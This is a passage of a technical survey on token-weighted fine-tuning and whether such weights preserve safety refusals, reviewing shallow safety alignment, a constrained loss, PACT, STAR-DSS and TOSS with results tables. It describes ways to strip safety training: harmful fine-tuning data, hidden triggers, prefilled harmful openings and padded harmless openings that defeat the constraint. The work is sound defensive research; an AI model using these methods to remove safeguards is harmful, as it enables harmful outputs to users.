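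### New answers and limits on drift

Other remedies change the training data or restrict how far the model can move. Group fine-tuning, the method in *GFT*, does some of both. For each prompt it collects eight answers, of which one is the demonstration, three come from a 72-billion-parameter teacher and four come from the model itself. Each answer *y* gets a reward *R* and then an advantage relative to its group:

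$$A(y)=\frac{R(y)-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

If five answers are right with reward 1 and three are wrong with reward 0, each right answer gets +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. A second rule, applied to tokens, keeps the ordinary gradient when the model gives a token a probability above a threshold and otherwise multiplies it by that probability, as DFT does. A threshold of 0.7 worked best. Group fine-tuning combines an external quality signal for whole answers with a confidence weight for tokens.

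On the MATH test, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 60.7% with SFT, 63.9% with the confidence weight alone, 66.0% with the group comparison alone and 70.5% with both. Accuracy on olympiad problems was highest, at 32.7%, with two outside answers and six of the model's own. With eight outside answers and none from the model, it was 22.5%, slightly below the untrained model's 23.4%. If nearly all the outside answers are correct, their advantages are close to zero and the model learns little from them.

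*GFT* compares this method with anchored SFT, which adds a KL penalty to DFT, and proximal SFT, which, much like PPO, clips updates that would move the model too far. These figures are plain averages of the paper's scores on six mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 48.3 | 36.6 | 36.0 |
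| SFT | 46.8 | 53.6 | 40.0 | 34.4 |
| DFT | 49.7 | 56.8 | 40.8 | 32.4 |
| Anchored SFT | 43.6 | 58.5 | 36.7 | 34.0 |
| Proximal SFT | 43.9 | 53.7 | 40.4 | 38.0 |
| GRPO | 49.4 | 58.8 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Group fine-tuning | 54.9 | 61.8 | 41.3 | 40.4 |

Anchored SFT did best on the larger Qwen model, where it beat SFT by 5 points, but it fell below SFT on the other three models. It improved variety more consistently. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, its average accuracy was about the same as DFT's, and its pass@16 was 5 to 7 points higher. Proximal SFT had its best result on Llama, an instruction-tuned model that was already fairly good at these tests. It raised the model's score by 2 points, while SFT, DFT and anchored SFT all made the model worse.

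Group fine-tuning scored highest throughout, but it also used answers from a much larger teacher model and a reward for correct answers. Without the teacher's answers, it averaged 59.3% on the larger Qwen model, close to GRPO's 58.8%.

Group fine-tuning also caused little forgetting. *GFT* trained Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, then tested it on two sets of simple word problems and on science and mathematics questions from MMLU. SFT lowered the three scores by 4.1, 7.6 and 6.0 points. Group fine-tuning lowered the first two by 0.3 and 1.7 and raised the third by 2.9, while GRPO changed them by −1.5, +1.8 and −1.6. SFT also produced the largest drift in KL divergence, but *GFT* measured drift on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and forgetting on Llama, so these results don't test whether drift and forgetting are linked.

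The paper's evidence on variety is weaker. It reports the highest pass@128 and pass@256 for group fine-tuning, but every method's average falls from pass@128 to pass@256, including group fine-tuning's, which drops from 62.2% to 61.9%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it can't fall as k grows. The figures also nearly match the ordinary accuracies elsewhere in the paper, so they are probably averages over the attempts. The results for reinforcement learning are more relevant. Starting GRPO after group fine-tuning gave larger gains on the harder tests than starting it after SFT, and running SFT, group fine-tuning and GRPO in sequence did best of all. *GFT* gives these reinforcement learning results only as graphs, for one model.

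Training on the model's own correct answers is a simpler way to limit drift, and it works with any token weight. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, DFT outperformed GRPO because it was trained on such answers.

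## Can token weights preserve safe behaviour when a model is fine-tuned again?

Fine-tuning can erase a model's safety training along with other abilities it learned earlier. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, usually with SFT followed by RLHF or DPO. Customers then fine-tune those models on their own data, through a company's service or on their own computers. Token weights might preserve the refusals, because much of this behaviour seems to depend on very few tokens.

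### Refusals and the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compares safety-trained models with the pretrained models they came from. The researchers tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned in pretraining that a text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore make a model refuse harmful instructions by changing only how its answers begin.

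Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between a safety-aligned model and its base model at each token of a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues use the term "shallow safety alignment" for alignment that mainly affects the first few tokens.

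Safety training is easy to undo because a safe model gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability, and SFT produces the largest gradients on unlikely tokens. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can have a milder version of the same effect. Llama-2-7B-Chat tends to open with a friendly phrase, while a dataset of summaries or database queries starts with the answer, so the first tokens again get large gradients. With Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, the share of harmful answers reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600. Qi and colleagues suggest that the early updates disturb the refusals as a side effect, which is consistent with this timing but not proven by it.

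### Newer models

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) finds the same decline over token positions in Llama 3, but it compares the pretrained Llama 3.1 with the safety-trained Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the change of version. *A2D* (2025) studies diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order, and finds that the divergence is highest at the first decoding steps whichever order the model uses. The effect therefore seems to depend on when a token is generated rather than on its position in the text.

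*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that both SFT and DPO learn mostly from the early tokens of a refusal because, once the refusal has begun, the pretrained model already predicts the rest well and the later tokens produce small gradients.

Some newer training methods reach deeper than the first few tokens. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports high divergence throughout the answer on safety data and very low divergence on general data. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow, citing the 2024 work, but its own training spreads the change over an assessment that the model writes before it decides. Divergence measures only how much the predictions changed, so these results don't show how well the deeper training survives further fine-tuning.

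### A weight that shrinks as a token moves

Qi and colleagues designed a loss that resists large changes from the safe model. Write π_safe for a frozen copy of that model and Δ_t for the log-probability of the demonstrated token under it minus the log-probability under the current model. The loss at position *t* is

$$\ell_t = \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\!\big(1+e^{\beta_t\Delta_t}\big), \qquad \Delta_t=\log\pi_{\text{safe}}(y_t)-\log\pi(y_t),$$

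where β_t sets the strength of the constraint. The derivative of log(1 + e^z) is the logistic function σ(z). Since the safe model is frozen, the gradient of Δ_t is −∇log π(y_t), and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla \ell_t = -\,2\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t).$$

This is the SFT gradient with a token weight of 2σ(β_tΔ_t). With *p*₀ for the token's probability under the safe model and *p* for its current probability, the weight is also

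$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+(p/p_0)^{\beta_t}}.$$

Before the first update, the two probabilities are equal and every weight is 1. If β is 2 and training has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, Δ is log(0.1/0.4), or −1.39, and the weight is 2σ(−2.77) = 2/17, or about 0.12. The weight would be 0.67 with β at 0.5 and 0.93 with β at 0.1. If the token's probability falls below its starting value, the weight rises above 1, up to a limit of 2.

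The weight depends on the ratio of a token's current probability to its starting probability. At β = 2, a token that starts at 0.5 can at most double in probability, so its weight never falls below 0.4. A token that starts at 0.001 has a weight of 0.02 once its probability reaches 0.01. The constraint is therefore tightest on tokens that the safe model found very unlikely, such as the opening of a harmful answer. But the weight never reaches 0, so it slows training without changing the result that training would reach if it continued indefinitely.

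### Results of the constraint

Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest, where the loss is close to that of ordinary SFT. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. This warm-up matters because all the weights start at 1, so the first updates could undo the model's refusals before the constraint takes effect. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

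| Fine-tuning data | Before | SFT | SFT with warm-up | Constrained | Constrained with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Examples of total obedience | 0 | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Hidden trigger, when present | 1.7 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Samsum | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
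| GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The paper mainly compares SFT without warm-up to the constrained loss with warm-up. On harmless data, warm-up alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the token weights add at most one point. On the harmful examples and the hidden trigger, warm-up helps little, and most of the improvement comes from the weights.

The constraint slightly reduced Llama's task performance. The model's score for overlap with the reference summaries on Samsum was 50.1 with the constraint and 51.7 with SFT, and its accuracy on GSM8K was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% with SFT. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT did no worse on GSM8K with the constraint, and after training on the harmful examples it gave harmful answers 1.9% of the time, compared with 81.6% for SFT.

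The choice of positions mattered. With β = 0.1 at every position, Llama gave harmful answers 86.2% of the time after fine-tuning on the harmful examples. With β = 2 at every position, the rate was 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell to 2.1%, from 25.5% before fine-tuning. A strong constraint on every token therefore damaged the model rather than just keeping it from changing.

### Protecting particular words

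In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) present PACT, a method that protects words instead of positions. They compared next-token probabilities in safety-trained and pretrained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, averaging the differences over the safety-trained model's answers to harmful questions. The 50 tokens with the largest differences include "I", "cannot" and "provide", but also the comma.

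Raising the logits of these tokens by 5 in the pretrained model cut its harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising 50 random tokens had no such effect. Blocking the 50 tokens increased harmful answers only to 41.5%. The tokens are enough to start a refusal, but the model can mostly refuse without them, which weakens the paper's claim that safety depends on them.

During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty keeps the probabilities of these 50 tokens close to the safe model's at every position. Wang and colleagues compared PACT with the constrained loss on 4,500 task examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. In the table, "harmful" is the percentage of harmful answers on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests.

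| Model and task | SFT, accuracy | Harmful | Constrained, accuracy | Harmful | PACT, accuracy | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 81.7 | 94.5 | 56.0 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 89.9 | 95.0 | 89.3 | 45.5 | 89.1 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, GSM8K | 75.6 | 87.0 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2-9B, GSM8K | 75.7 | 86.0 | 78.6 | 42.5 | 79.8 | 14.5 |

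The constrained loss protected these models far less than it had protected Llama 2. One reason may be that they were trained for longer, since a weight that only slows the change gives less protection over a longer run. Wang and colleagues' settings imply about 7,500 updates, compared with roughly 50 for the 100 harmful examples in the original experiment. The result also depends on the test. When Qwen was trained on GSM8K with the constrained loss, 80.0% of its answers were harmful on HarmBench but 10.9% on the StrongREJECT benchmark.

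PACT did much better, but little of its success came from the choice of tokens. On the news task, a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary left the HarmBench score at 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered the score to 69.0%, and weighting them by importance lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from mixing in predictions that the safe model made without the user's prompt. The safe model is less likely to refuse when it is given a harmful request followed by the start of a harmful answer, and removing the request partly restores the refusal.

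Ordinary SFT on the news task without any harmful data barely changed Qwen's safety (8.0% on HarmBench, compared with 7.0% before). The accidental damage seen in Llama 2 therefore doesn't occur with every model and task.

### Judging an answer as it unfolds

A frozen safe model doesn't judge the training text. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) adds such a judgement from a guard model, a separate model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The guard reads each training answer in growing pieces and gives a probability *V* that the text so far is safe. The loss for each token in the latest piece is

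$$V\cdot(-\log p)\;+\;(1-V)\,\lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{safe}}).$$

Training is ordinary SFT when *V* is near 1, but when *V* is near 0 the token has almost no weight and the second term pulls the model back towards its safe version. This method, STAR-DSS, sets a graded weight for each token from an external quality signal.

The main experiments trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two datasets. One contained only harmful examples, and the other mixed GSM8K problems, harmful examples and safe refusals in a 9:1:1 ratio. The safety score is the percentage of safe answers on HEx-PHI.

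| Method | All harmful data, safety | Mixed data, safety | Mixed data, GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.9 | 73.9 | 35.0 |
| Constrained loss of Qi and colleagues | 35.8 | 44.6 | 8.0 |
| Dropping every answer the guard flags | 56.4 | 83.3 | 35.6 |
| STAR-DSS | 72.1 | 86.1 | 35.1 |

On the mixed data, which are closer to what an honest customer might upload, STAR-DSS was less than three points safer than dropping whole answers that the guard flagged. Its advantage is greater when the guard makes more mistakes. With a guard that missed 18% of the harmful examples instead of 3%, safety on a second benchmark fell by 22.9 points when flagged answers were dropped and by 3.8 points with STAR-DSS.

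The paper also proves an upper bound on the trained model's rate of harmful answers. The bound is the safe model's rate of harmful answers, plus the guard's worst-case miss rate, plus √(2ε), where ε is the KL divergence from the safe model over a whole answer. Once ε reaches 0.5, the last term is 100%, so the bound no longer rules out any rate. In a 250-token answer, an average divergence of only 0.002 per token brings ε to 0.5, so the theorem offers little practical assurance.

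### Removing the riskiest tokens

TOSS, the method of Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, gives risky tokens a weight of 0. It resembles *Token Cleaning* with different reference models. One copy of the safe model learns from harmful answers and another from useful ones. The score of a token is

$$\text{Score}(y_t)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{harmful}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{useful}}(y_t)}.$$

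A token with a probability of 0.30 under the harmful copy and 0.03 under the useful one scores 2.3. TOSS ranks all tokens in the dataset by this score and excludes the highest-scoring 10%.

Li and colleagues first tried ignoring the first five tokens of every answer. This made the model safer than one trained with ordinary SFT but worse at its task, and some later tokens also moved it towards the harmful copy. They then tested TOSS on 90,000 ordinary examples mixed with 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o chose between each model's answer and the ordinary SFT model's, so a 50% win rate means no difference. These are the win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

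| Method | Safety, HEx-PHI | Safety, Anthropic's test | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring random tokens | 65.0 | 52.5 | 48.0 |
| SEAL, which drops whole examples | 68.8 | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| TOSS | 87.5 | 88.8 | 68.4 |

TOSS also beat SFT on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with win rates of 69.9%, 83.2% and 57.3%. But a win rate doesn't measure how often a model still produces harmful answers, and SFT on data that are one-fifth harmful is a weak baseline. Even ignoring random tokens won 65.0% of the HEx-PHI comparisons on Llama 3, so a modest lead on that test means little, though TOSS's lead is much larger. In a separate comparison, dropping whole examples by their average TOSS score did substantially worse, which supports working at the level of tokens.

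### Truth is harder to protect

Shen and colleagues credit two methods, SEAT and Forgetting, with preserving a model's ability to recognise gaps in its knowledge, so that fine-tuning doesn't train it to make up answers. The evidence for Forgetting is indirect, because its score can penalise an unfamiliar truth as readily as a falsehood.

The safety methods don't transfer easily to factual accuracy either, because judging whether a token is accurate requires knowledge of the facts. A guard trained to detect danger would presumably rate "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as safe and give every word its full weight. TOSS would need a reference model trained on falsehoods, but false statements have no common pattern comparable to compliance with harmful requests.

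### Harm that no single token carries

Token weights work best when the harm is in particular tokens. The sentences of an answer can each be harmless but together give dangerous instructions. STAR-DSS can lower the weight once the guard detects the danger, but the earlier sentences will already have received nearly full weight.

A training example can be harmful because of what it leaves out. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* cites evidence that training on insecure code can make a model less safe in general. If a program is insecure because it never checks its input, no token in it contains the fault, and the missing check has no tokens to weight.

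### Control over the training

Someone who downloads a model can set every token weight back to 1, so these methods are a safeguard only where a provider runs the fine-tuning and the customer supplies just the data. Even then, a malicious customer can adapt the data. Harmful answers with a longer harmless opening defeated the constrained loss, because it barely restrains tokens after the fifth.

Deeper safety training, which teaches a model to return to a refusal after the start of a harmful answer, stays with the model when someone downloads it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat this way. The training reduced the model's rate of harmful answers from 42.1% to 2.8% when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied. But ordinary SFT on 100 harmful examples still raised the rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model.

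### Bad habits

A weight based on the model's own probabilities preserves whatever the model already does. Suppose a model usually complies with a certain kind of harmful request and gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01. If the new data teach it to refuse, DFT pushes that word's logit up only a hundredth as hard as SFT does. The constrained loss starts at full strength, but with β = 2 its weight falls to 0.02 by the time the word's probability reaches 0.1. Both rules would slow harmful training of a safe model for the same reason. DFT would also give almost no weight to the refusals in Qi and colleagues' deeper safety training, because a refusal is an unlikely continuation of a harmful answer.

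The experiments on PACT, STAR-DSS, TOSS and the constrained loss don't test whether token weights also preserve harmful habits, because they all start from safe models and count keeping old behaviour as success. The closest evidence is DFT's poor result on Natural Questions, where it apparently reinforced what the model already predicted. Token weights may reinforce harmful habits in the same way, but a test would have to start with a model that has such a habit and try to train it away.
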